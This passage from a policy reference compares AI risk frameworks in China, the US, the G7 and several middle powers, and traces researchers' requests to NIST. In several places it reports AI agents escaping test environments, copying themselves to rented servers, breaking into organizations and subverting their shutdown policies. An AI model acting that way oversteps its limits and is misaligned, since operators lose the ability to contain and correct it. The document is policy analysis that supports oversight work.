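These ratings are higher than the AI RMF's on all three risks. On loss of control, they are lower than the rating of the October 2026 Key Practices, which US agencies wrote for a much narrower audience two years after version 1.0 of China's framework.

### Why the language is there

Some scientists who advise China's leaders worry about losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports a warning from Zheng Nanning that this could happen through recursive self-improvement. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI that April. The preface to version 3.0, a year later, raises the same concern, though that does not show that he put it there. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called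 for vigilance over frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems, a concern that matches that summer's incidents.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. A rare disaster can rank low under the AI RMF for the same reason.

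Diplomacy also explains some of the text. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government program, and included a call for an AI institution within the United Nations. It published the framework in both Chinese and English. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the day after version 3.0 came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it while urging all countries to stop AI from "getting out of control". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily had just dismissed American executives' calls for slower development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Having its own framework helps Beijing argue that any global safety system must include China.

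Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers. The government launched it at a domestic event and took a different initiative to the United Nations a week later. TC260 released version 3.0 in the same week of the year as the earlier versions, so its release shortly before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump may not have been timed for diplomatic reasons.

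A third explanation is that the party wants control of everything, including AI. Sheehan and Singer describe a fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* treats the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one official's essay as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. That is weak evidence, because Chinese officials have long used the slogan for technology in general, and it could as easily refer to censorship or to foreign suppliers. A general wish for control explains why content and public opinion take up so much of the list, but not the passages on self-replication and self-improvement, because the party already has rules on content and doesn't need such scenarios to justify them.

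Advisers' concern best explains those two passages, and the other motives help explain why officials were willing to publish them. Because the Party insists on controlling information, it has its own reasons to listen to scientists who think AI could become uncontrollable.

### Binding rules in 2026

China's binding AI rules have mostly been about content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that catastrophic risk had appeared in Chinese policy only in non-binding documents. Official follow-up to version 2.0 was at first modest. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on classifying and responding to AI security incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that they did not explicitly address frontier risks. It also reported that a revision of China's cyberspace legislation mentioned AI without adding binding duties for developers.

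In July 2025 a state research academy, with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and others, published safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reports that the commitments added frontier risks to a 2024 version and that the academy planned to follow up through disclosure and testing.

China took its first firmer step on loss of control in May 2026, when the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. If the policy applies to agents still in development, it would cover the model that copied itself to a rented server, which version 1.0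 of the framework probably did not cover. But the duty to "improve" sets no minimum standard, so a regulator would struggle to show that a company had breached it.

A mandatory national standard on agent safety could set the minimum requirements. Drafting had begun by September 2026. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. A Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was also speeding up research into a broader AI law.

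Enforcement is harder to judge, and there appears to be no public case of a regulator punishing a developer over loss of control. The nearest evidence concerns a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Its translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Labels on AI-generated content are easier to police because an inspector can see whether a label is there. Testing whether a shutdown mechanism would work on a model that resists it is much harder.

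In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. A mandatory standard could require Moonshot to test for such behavior before release, but it would do little to constrain someone abroad who downloaded an open-weight model and built an agent with it.

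## How frameworks in other countries compare

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and have to govern models that companies in the United States or China have already trained. Schwab and colleagues call the more influential of these governments "AI middle powers". Their August 2026 working paper covers twenty jurisdictions: the European Union, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan; Israel and the United Arab Emirates; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; Brazil, Chile and Peru; and Canada and Australia. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build general-purpose models, but both fall short of California's threshold for a frontier model on estimated computing power.

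### How the study counted rules

The researchers searched official legal and regulatory sources up to July 30, 2026, and recorded provisions in four areas:

- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluation and verification, meaning tests of what a model does and checks on claims about it
- prohibitions, together with monitoring for breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

The study included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it called for action on a risk specific to such models. Any provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift qualified a document, even if the rest of it concerned AI in general, because narrow AI systems do not carry these risks. This made the study unusually likely to find provisions on the two risks, so its low counts for them are stronger evidence that such provisions are rare.

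The search produced 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Only 85 provisions (22 percent) are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision in force. The largest group is 126 recommendations from bodies with no power to enforce them. The researchers normally logged one provision per section of a document, so the totals show how much governments have written rather than how strict they are.

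### What the study found on loss of control and CBRN

Eleven risk assessment provisions cover loss of control and eleven cover CBRN uplift, compared with 21 each for cyber risks and fundamental rights. Five of the loss of control provisions and six of the CBRN provisions call for assessment before a model's release. All of these come from the EU except one CBRN provision, which is in Singapore's voluntary AI Verify testing framework.

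Prohibitions are rarer still. Of the 127 in the study, one concerns CBRN uplift and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. More concern loss of control, but nearly three-quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates. None of the 127 specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

The bans on loss of control also differ in substance. Emirati ethics documents say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for real-time kill switches, while India wants human approval for critical autonomous actions. An agent that copied itself to a rented server would exceed the New South Wales limit, but it would violate the Emirati principle only if it also hurt or deceived someone.

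The law is stronger than the single CBRN prohibition suggests. Schwab and colleagues excluded defense and national security documents, where governments may well address weapons, and existing criminal law covers a person who builds a chemical weapon with a model's help. But most of these countries lack a rule for the company that trained the model.

The researchers chose the study's twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so its percentages can't be generalized worldwide. They based their categories partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU scores best. They relied on AI-assisted translation for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, so the findings on South Korea carry some extra risk of error. They also recorded what documents require, which can differ from practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though the study includes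 no binding law from Japan.

### The G7 code of conduct

Schwab and colleagues found that the twenty jurisdictions draw on the same few international texts. One is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published in October 2023. Sixteen of the twenty belong to a wider group that supports the Hiroshima process. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that G7 digital and technology ministers endorsed a package that includes the code on December 1, 2023.

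The G7 asks developers to test advanced systems at several points, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. It also asks them to pay attention, "as appropriate", to a list of risks. One is that AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domain. The list also includes offensive cyber capabilities, harmful bias, privacy violations, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

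The G7 list includes self-replication, one way a system could escape control, but does not mention escape itself or use the phrase "loss of control." It has no separate entry for a model that disables its monitors without copying itself, although a developer could consider that under health and safety.

The code also states that organizations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Like NIST's instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present, this sets a limit but gives no criteria for judging when a system has crossed it.

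The G7 may not be the original source of the wording on self-replication. President Biden's executive order came out the same month and also covered tests for self-replication. Because the United States belongs to the G7, officials could have taken the idea from either document and put it in the other.

### Six national approaches

**United Kingdom.** The UK has no general AI law. Its twelve binding provisions in the study come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none applies to developers of general-purpose models as such. Its non-binding documents name more kinds of risk than those of any other jurisdiction outside the EU, so they very probably include CBRN misuse and loss of control. But they name these risks only where the state promises to monitor them. The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 approach to evaluations and the EU's code of practice are the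 only documents in the study that call for testing human uplift.

**Japan.** The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is a guide for organizations that use AI in their operations. It defines controllability as the degree to which an organization can limit the impact of a system's autonomous behavior. One of its four categories, "Observable but Uncontrollable", describes a loss of control in which staff can see a fault but cannot intervene. But the institute is also concerned that staff who cannot find the cause of a fault will shut down too much, which can happen only if the shutdown works.

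**Singapore.** The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) lists bias, misuse, false output and "value alignment" among its concerns, and calls for research to improve "model alignment with human intention and values". It also considers harms to society as a whole that emerge only after people start using AI. It suggests more flexible laws for these harms and possibly no-fault insurance, which pays victims without proof of who was to blame. Such insurance would partly address the problem of outsiders bearing the cost, up to the limit of what insurers can pay.

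Singapore added a framework for AI agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement from MDDI, describes it as guidance for organizations that deploy agents. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), these organizations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, adopt technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. Limiting in advance what an agent can do would reduce the damage from a loss of control, whether or not the framework was meant to address that danger.

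Outside the EU, only South Korea has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its 2025 Framework Act and a 2026 decree require risk management and testing. The Act refers to areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and fundamental rights, but doesn't name any catastrophic risk. The decree covers a model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, is state of the art, and meets a test of severity. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 could be subject to the EU's stricter duties but not Korea's.

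South Korea's voluntary guidelines for the financial sector ask companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could escalate into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. This includes near misses, which California's SB 53 does not require developers to report.

**Canada.** The government's 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises to expand the national AI safety institute but imposes no duty on developers. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert attributed Canada's preference for sector-by-sector rules to a focus on commercializing AI. The study reports no specific Canadian provision on CBRN misuse or loss of control.

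Australia's national rules that bind companies mainly concern online safety and apply to internet services. New South Wales gives the closest attention to loss of control. Its 2026 assessment framework, which is mandatory for the state's own agencies, includes questions about shutdown and deception. An agency buying software to sort planning applications must therefore consider these questions, but no Australian rule in the study requires the company that trained the underlying model to do so.

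### The frameworks compared

The table applies this reference's coverage scale to the six countries, the G7 code, and the US and Chinese texts. The ratings for the UK, South Korea, Canada and New South Wales, and Singapore's CBRN rating, are based on the findings of Schwab and colleagues. A dash means there is no finding specific enough to support a rating, which is different from "not named".

| Framework | CBRN misuse | Loss of control | Autonomous replication | Bias | Privacy | Legal force |
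|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF (2023) | Not named | Not named | Not named | Assessed | Assessed | Voluntary |
| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Assessed | Not named | Not named | Assessed | Assessed | Voluntary |
| China, version 2.0 (2025) | Explained | Explained | Named | Explained | Explained | Voluntary, with standards to follow |
| G7 code (2023) | Assessed | Not named | Named | Assessed | Assessed | Voluntary |
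| UK guidance and strategies | Probably named | Probably named | – | – | – | No binding duty on model developers |
| Japan, *Approach Book* (2026) | – | Named | – | – | – | Guidance |
| Singapore, generative AI framework and AI Verify | Assessed, on a generous reading | – | – | At least named | At least named | Voluntary |
| South Korea, Framework Act (2025) | Not named | Not named | Not named | – | – | Binding |
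| Canada, voluntary code and strategy | – | – | – | – | – | Voluntary |
| New South Wales, assessment framework (2026) | – | Assessed, on a generous reading | Named | – | – | Mandatory for state agencies |

The gaps for the UK, Japan and Canada matter less than they seem to, because all three governments have already backed a G7 text under which developers should test for CBRN risks and self-replication. The G7 text is voluntary, as is most of the national guidance.

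Three voluntary texts call for assessing CBRN misuse. Only New South Wales calls for assessing loss of control, in a rule that applies to public agencies. CBRN misuse is easier to test for because evaluators can measure how much a model helps a person. Testing whether a system would evade its operators requires a different kind of experiment, and the G7 list gives developers no reason to design one.

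Few frameworks both bind developers and cover extreme risks. South Korea's is the only one in the table that imposes binding duties on developers, and it names none of the three extreme risks. The EU, which is not in the table, does both through its AI Act and the more detailed code of practice that goes with it.

### Why most of these countries regulate use

Governments in the study ban uses of AI almost four times as often as they ban capabilities, with 90 prohibitions on uses and 24 on capabilities. A use rule might forbid making sexual deepfakes, while a capability rule forbids developers to release a model that can do something dangerous, regardless of who uses it.

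Part of the explanation is that a country with no frontier developer cannot license or tax the company that decides what a model can do, but it can supervise the banks, hospitals and websites that use the model. About four-fifths of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on AI. A financial regulator already has a list of companies to write to and staff who can follow up, so it can add AI to its guidance without waiting for a new law.

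Existing law also determines which harms get attention. Prohibitions cluster in manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where a legislature can often extend an existing offense. It has no such offense to extend to releasing an AI system that resists shutdown. Schwab and colleagues propose this reliance on existing institutions as a hypothesis, and it fits their data well.

Policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that governing deployment is the realistic course for such countries. He expects enforcement against frontier developers to remain politically fragile even in the EU. Leaving model oversight to others would also save work, since twenty governments testing the same model for the same danger would duplicate much of it.

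A country can regulate AI models themselves without hosting a frontier developer, as South Korea does. According to published estimates, no company based there had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations by July 2026, so the models the country's decree was likely to cover came from abroad. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills with duties for developers, but none has passed. A large market makes it easier to regulate foreign developers, because a company that dislikes the rules can more easily withdraw from a small market.

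Rules on use are a reasonable way to deal with frequent harms. The police can pursue people who make deepfakes, and each case may deter others. But these rules are a poor defense against a mass-casualty attack, because enforcement starts after someone has broken them.

Reporting rules that regulators borrow from other fields have similar gaps. If a bank's AI agent copied itself to an outside server, the bank might have no duty to report it unless customer data leaked, a service went down or a suspicious payment occurred. Relying on rules about AI use to manage extreme risks therefore makes sense only if some other government controls what developers release, and in the United States that control is still mostly voluntary.

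### Whether a safety institute makes up for a thin framework

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and some of these bodies do more than their countries' written frameworks ask of companies. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests dangerous capabilities, human uplift and safeguards. Such tests can reveal facts about a model that guidance would not, and they provide an outside check, which is uncommon elsewhere in the study. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 involve organizations assessing themselves and only 30 allow for an independent third party.

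The UK institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Evaluators in general report uneven access and testing periods of days instead of weeks. If the institute found that a model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, it could warn the company and ministers but could not order a delay to the release. Of the eleven bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on its own findings.

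A government might still step in by other means, as the US government did when it temporarily blocked two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds. That was easier because Anthropic is an American company. The British government could restrict a foreign model in the UK, but the developer could still release it elsewhere, and an attacker could use it from there.

Testing also carries risks, as Kimi K3's escape from one of the institute's test environments showed. A country that expands testing therefore needs strict containment rules for testers as well as developers.

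An institute can supply the evidence for "assessed" on the coverage scale, at least for the models it receives. "Controlled" requires that someone have a duty to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues see this duty as a matter of legal mandate, which a country could change without first reaching an international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

Purchasing rules are a quicker but narrower way for governments to attach consequences to a test. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major model update. The checks bind only companies that sell to the government, and the study does not report that they cover CBRN misuse or loss of control. If several large economies added those risks to their checks and asked for the same evidence, developers would have a commercial reason to produce it for all of them.

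## What safety researchers asked governments to add

A government that wanted to add extreme risks to its framework could draw on the suggestions safety researchers have been sending NIST since 2021. NIST seemed receptive at first. Barrett and colleagues recount that it wrote in a December 2021 concept paper for the AI RMF that catastrophic risks to society required managing the combined risk of unlikely but severe events. It also mentioned the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", meaning that they reliably act as people intend.

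NIST wanted guidance that organizations could act on. Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke at UC Berkeley assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write such guidance on catastrophic risks, so they drafted some themselves. They published their paper in 2022 and revised it in February 2023, a month after NIST released the AI RMF.

### Draft text for NIST

The four researchers kept a recommendation only if a company could act on it at reasonable cost, an outsider could check the result, and it fit existing standards. They also wanted it to stay usable for about ten years. They put ideas that needed more work on a list for later versions. In the recommendations they kept, they ask companies to find, rate and report dangers, but do not set a level of danger at which work must stop.

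To find dangers, a company would list the ways people might use its system beyond the intended purpose, including useful ones. It would also list malicious and accidental misuses, and note whether each is an attack on the AI system or a use of the system to attack something else. For a drug-discovery model, theft of the model would go in the first group and its use to design a toxin in the second.

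Security, product, policy and ethics staff would list possible misuses together. They would repeat the exercise at every major stage, from planning to retirement, and at least once a year. The company could then announce which uses it forbids. Barrett and colleagues cite OpenAI, which described possible misuses of its GPT-2 model in 2019 and later announced which uses of GPT-3 it would not allow.

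To rate dangers, they offer a scale from "very low" to "very high", copied almost entirely from NIST's SP 800-30. Their main addition is a set of factors that could make a system's effects catastrophic for society:

- the same model failing in several critical services at once
- harms, including bias, that add up across a large population
- many possible high-impact uses, or an ability to speed up the improvement of AI itself
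- a badly specified goal, such as a crude metric that stands in for what the designers want

A general-purpose model could have several of these factors before anyone has chosen a use for it. The researchers also tell companies not to ignore a severe scenario just because nobody can measure it yet, and to ask whether their answers would change over periods longer than a year. A 1 percent annual chance of disaster adds up to almost 10 percent over ten years, which a company looking only at the next year would miss.

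The scale's top rating covers too wide a range of harms. A single death can be enough for "high", and "very high" requires only multiple severe effects, so a factory accident that killed three workers and destroyed the plant could get the same rating as a pandemic. Barrett and colleagues let companies use numerical estimates instead, which would separate the two, but a company that used the scale as written would have to make the distinction itself.

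The researchers proposed that developers tell outsiders, by the time of deployment, which risk factors a system has, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They would accept a statement that a possible risk needs more research. Developers could keep risks to their own reputation or finances mostly internal, but would also tell outsiders about risks to other people and to society. All of this applies "as appropriate in context", so a company could choose to disclose very little.

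### What reached the AI RMF

The draft AI RMF that NIST published in March 2022 left out the concept paper's passage on catastrophe. On April 28, Barrett, Hendrycks and four other UC Berkeley researchers (2022) asked NIST in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* to put the passage back, citing SP 800-30 as a precedent. A day later, Schuett and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, made the same request and cited the same precedent in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*.

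The Future of Life Institute (2022), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, also raised catastrophic and unacceptable risks in its comments. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022), a summary of an anonymous comment to NIST.

NIST's next draft, in August, included an instruction to stop work when catastrophic risks are present. Over a few months, several groups had asked NIST to address catastrophic risk, so their letters probably had some effect, though no single group can claim the credit. But NIST had raised the subject before any of these letters arrived, so at most they persuaded it to return to its own idea.

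The groups also got less than they asked for. NIST did not restore the language on alignment. In the concept paper, NIST had singled out effects that were "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", but in the August draft it wrote that effects could be lasting or brief, likely or unlikely, widespread or local, and large or small, a description that fits any risk.

The August instruction to stop resembles a different request in the April letter from Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley. In March, NIST had told managers to consider whether to design, develop or deploy a system "at all". The group asked NIST to go further and encourage organizations to avoid systems that pose unacceptable risks. The August instruction does that, though it allows work to resume once the risks are under control.

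Shared wording is better evidence of influence than shared subject matter. In March NIST wrote of "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model, and the Berkeley group suggested "use (or abuse/misuse)". The final text has "use (or abuse or misuse)", and NIST is unlikely to have chosen that parenthesis independently. The group also warned that describing a system as having a single "use" or "purpose" was a poor fit for general-purpose models. The final MAP 1.1 uses the plurals "intended purposes" and "potentially beneficial uses".

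Other similarities are coincidences or have more than one possible source:

- MEASURE 3.2, on tracking risks that nobody can yet measure well, follows a passage that was already in the March draft. The Berkeley group praised it but did not suggest it.
- Between August and the final version, NIST added that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. Barrett and colleagues had warned against ignoring unmeasured dangers, but the US Chamber of Commerce had also asked NIST to address them, "without limiting innovation and investments". The new sentence gives each side half of what it wanted.
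- In August the instruction to stop was under "Risk Tolerance". A reviewer at Avanade, a consulting firm, objected that companies set priorities by measuring risk, not by their tolerance for it. In the final text the instruction is under a new heading, "Risk Prioritization".

NIST accepted small edits more readily than new duties. It did not adopt the impact scale, the list of catastrophic factors or the disclosure of those factors. It also did not act on most of Schuett and Anderljung's suggestions, including separate entries for misuse and alignment among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. They had also asked NIST to rank risks partly by "optionality", the extent to which people can choose not to be exposed. That would have raised the priority of catastrophic risks such as epidemics, which people cannot opt out of. They suggested that NIST commit to updating the framework about every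 two years, but NIST promised a formal review by 2028, five years after publication.

In their February 2023 revision, Barrett and colleagues link most of their recommendations to subcategories of the AI RMF, usually MAP 1.1 or MAP 5.1. The advice is therefore compatible with NIST's text, but this does not mean NIST adopted it. Barrett and colleagues write that NIST had treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge for the framework than as a topic for detailed guidance.

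### Profiles for general-purpose models and agents

The researchers' largest request for later work was an AI RMF profile for general-purpose models. They divided AI systems into a few leading general-purpose models, the products that companies build on them, and the many small, narrow-purpose systems. The profile would put most of its demands on the developers of the leading models and add little work for anyone else.

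Their plan added something to each of the four functions.

| Function | Addition for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Govern | Divide responsibilities between the model's developer and the companies that build products on it |
| Map | Look for new uses, misuses and risks after training as well as before, including failures across several critical services |
| Measure | Have red teams work with the model at length to find abilities that its designers did not expect |
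| Manage | Increase the computing power used for training in steps, and test the model after each step |

Stepwise training is the most demanding of these. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 81 times the computing power of its last one. If it triples the amount each time, it will train and test three intermediate models, and may discover a dangerous ability before the final run. If it trains each model from scratch, the three will together use about 48 percent as much computing power as the final one. A developer in a close race might be unwilling to use that much extra computing power, and NIST could not require it to.

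The Berkeley group published the profile in 2023. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes version 1.1 as the first annual update in *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Under MAP 1.5, the profile calls for risk thresholds that would prevent unacceptable risks, and under MANAGE 1.1 it makes the most important steps part of each decision to proceed. These additions help fill the gap in the AI RMF between finding a danger and deciding what to do about it, although the developer still sets the thresholds.

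NIST's own Generative AI Profile met part of the request for a profile on general-purpose models, but NIST wrote it in response to a presidential order, not directly because of the Berkeley paper.

In February 2026 the Berkeley center published a second profile, for AI agents, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four others (PPC Land, *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, 2026). They argue that earlier approaches, which focus on a model, cannot adequately cover systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals. A developer could list every use it intends for an agent and still miss a step the agent chooses for itself.

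The profile contributes most clearly to the Map function, because it identifies dangers that NIST left out of the main framework. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) says these include agents that subvert oversight, replicate themselves or collude with one another. It accepts that the risks are real but argues that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address".

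A shutdown mechanism is of little use if the agent can edit the rules that determine when operators use it. Such access weakens the profile's contribution to the Manage and Measure functions. Eight months later, US agencies adopted part of the remedy in their Key Practices, telling operators to keep agents away from monitoring tools and logs.

The Berkeley profiles have less force than NIST's own documents. A supplier whose contract required it to follow the AI RMF would not have to follow a university's extension of the framework unless the contract mentioned the extension too.

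### Outside testers, thresholds and insider threats

After the AI RMF came out, the requests became more technical. In February 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonprofit research group, answered NIST's request for information on testing AI. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, argued that outsiders must be able to check what developers claim, and that this takes four things:

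- access to the model beyond what paying customers get, such as the ability to fine-tune it, over a secure connection
- independence, with the outside testers choosing the methods and scope
- expertise, which for weapons risks may mean bringing in government specialists
- enough time, money and computing power

These conditions conflict, because a tester that depends on the developer for money and computing power has a reason not to upset it. Ee and colleagues suggest that governments could pay for the testing or supply the computing power instead. They also want a separate body to police conflicts of interest among testers, as oversight boards do for financial auditors. NIST could recommend such a body but could not make developers comply.

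Ee and colleagues also asked for layers of protection that fail independently. If two filters each miss 1 percent of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 will get past both. If the same trick defeats both filters, the second adds almost nothing. The red team that AI 800-1 recommends might reveal a shared weakness, but the developer chooses the team, so the guidance does not guarantee the independence they wanted.

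The researchers' request for incident plans fared better. They wanted developers to plan for dangerous capabilities involving weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy, to be ready to withdraw a model, and to share their plans with federal agencies. The October 2026 Key Practices cover much of this for agents that act outside their limits. By then, agents had broken into several organizations, and those incidents probably influenced the agencies more than the researchers' 2024 letter.

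In 2024 Jonas Schuett and four colleagues at GovAI commented on the first draft of AI 800-1 from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They recommended that developers base release decisions on thresholds for what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, rather than on a comparison of estimated risk with a set limit, because risk estimates are unreliable. They also recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case requires the developer to state its reasoning, so critics can challenge specific steps.

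They also asked the institute to consider covering biological design tools and to explain how developers should monitor agents after release. In the second draft, the institute still excluded smaller specialized models and tied release decisions to the developer's own risk tolerance.

In March 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, commented on that second draft. It told the U.S. AI Safety Institute that the guidance should divide an AI system's life into seven stages, from data collection to maintenance, instead of following an international scheme in which the stages overlap. A safeguard such as removing weapons data belongs at a particular stage, and after training it is too late. The nonprofit also proposed a new practice of studying which misuses escaped detection and why the safeguards failed.

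The commenters' most original request was to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat. Companies already guard against employees who misuse their access, and the commenters worried that an agent with legitimate access might drift from its task or work with other agents to get around controls. The change would have added a loss of control risk to guidance that otherwise covered only human misuse. The guidance apparently stayed a draft, so the institute may never have decided on the idea. The Key Practices later took a similar approach, telling operators to expect agents to exploit weaknesses.

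### Objections

Industry groups worried about cost. BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted NIST to help companies identify "consequential" systems and focus on them, for example by asking whether a system could cause serious injury or threaten human rights. A model with dangerous biological knowledge would meet that test if the company considered misuse as well as intended use. Cost matters most for small companies. A startup with five employees cannot assemble all the specialists that Barrett and colleagues want involved when a company lists misuses.

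The safety researchers largely accept the point, and GovAI's researchers proposed lighter practices for less capable models. Deciding which models should be covered is harder. Barrett and colleagues expected their profile to apply to a few systems. By 2024 GovAI's researchers estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the size and training criteria in the federal definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition also requires strong performance at dangerous tasks, and the researchers thought few of these models, if any, posed serious risks. But a cautious small company might not know that it was exempt. The researchers suggested explicitly including some models, such as any trained with more than 10^26 operations, and explicitly excluding others, such as those that handle only images.

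Other critics thought that requests about catastrophe would draw attention away from harm to workers and violations of civil rights, but some researchers raised both kinds of concern. Newman, who complained that NIST had left harm to workers out of the Generative AI Profile, co-wrote the Berkeley paper with three others. Its section on human rights tells companies to ask how a system could affect decent work, including by displacing workers. In their April 2022 letter, the Berkeley researchers also asked NIST to recognize the people who label training data, often as outsourced workers, as stakeholders in an AI system.

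Including these subjects does not settle how a company should divide its time. Barrett and colleagues argue that catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most, so preventing them is partly a matter of fairness. That is a good reason to care about both kinds of harm, but it does not help a manager who can run only one more test this month decide which harm to test for. The researchers also count bias across a large population as a possible route to catastrophe, which puts civil rights on their scale but makes "catastrophic" cover very different events.

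The most serious doubt is whether such demands can work in a voluntary framework. Schuett and Anderljung feared that some companies would treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise and engage only superficially with unlikely but severe risks. They recommended internal audits to check whether the framework was working. Internal auditors could catch a neglected procedure, but they work for the company whose leaders decide how much risk to accept.

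The Institute for Security and Technology argued that careful companies benefit anyway, through fewer lawsuits, easier hiring and better access to government contracts. It cited a report by the consulting firm Bain, which found that companies with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work. This may be because well-run companies are better at both responsible AI and making a profit from AI. Most of the benefits on the institute's list also come from avoiding common problems that customers and courts notice, so they give a company little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that may never happen.

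Voluntary guidance makes some demands easier to meet. A developer that wants to test for misuse can use the Berkeley list instead of writing its own, and a government can borrow from it if it later writes a rule. Outside access and independent testing depend much more on legal compulsion, because they require a company to give up control over what others learn about its product.

### Requests and outcomes

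| Request | Who asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the passage on catastrophic risk and alignment | Barrett and colleagues; Schuett and Anderljung | Partly met: NIST added the instruction to stop, but nothing on alignment |
| Include misuse in the discussion of security | Barrett and colleagues | Met, almost word for word |
| Make listing misuses a routine part of Map | Barrett and colleagues | Not in the AI RMF; AI 800-1 calls for threat profiles |
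| Rate impacts up to societal catastrophe and disclose the risk factors | Barrett and colleagues | Not met; GOVERN 4.2 covers communication about impacts in general |
| Add misuse and alignment to the characteristics of trustworthy AI | Schuett and Anderljung | Not met |
| Write a profile for general-purpose models | Barrett and colleagues | Partly met by the Generative AI Profile, which a presidential order required |
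| Give outside testers access and independence | Ee and colleagues | Not guaranteed; developers can still choose their own testers |
| Plan for incidents involving dangerous capabilities | Ee and colleagues | Largely met for agents in 2026, after real incidents |
| Base release decisions on capability thresholds and safety cases | GovAI researchers, 2024 | The second draft of AI 800-1 still relied on the developer's own risk tolerance |
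| Consider covering biological design tools | GovAI researchers, 2024 | Not met in the second draft |
| Treat an AI model as a possible insider threat | Institute for Security and Technology | No final AI 800-1; the 2026 Key Practices take a similar approach |

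## General risk frameworks or separate rules for frontier AI

In most of their requests to NIST, researchers assumed that a voluntary framework for every industry could also address extreme risks. The main alternative is separate rules only for developers of the most capable models, aimed at catastrophic harm. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act, three US states have passed their own, and six companies signed a voluntary federal version in September 2026.

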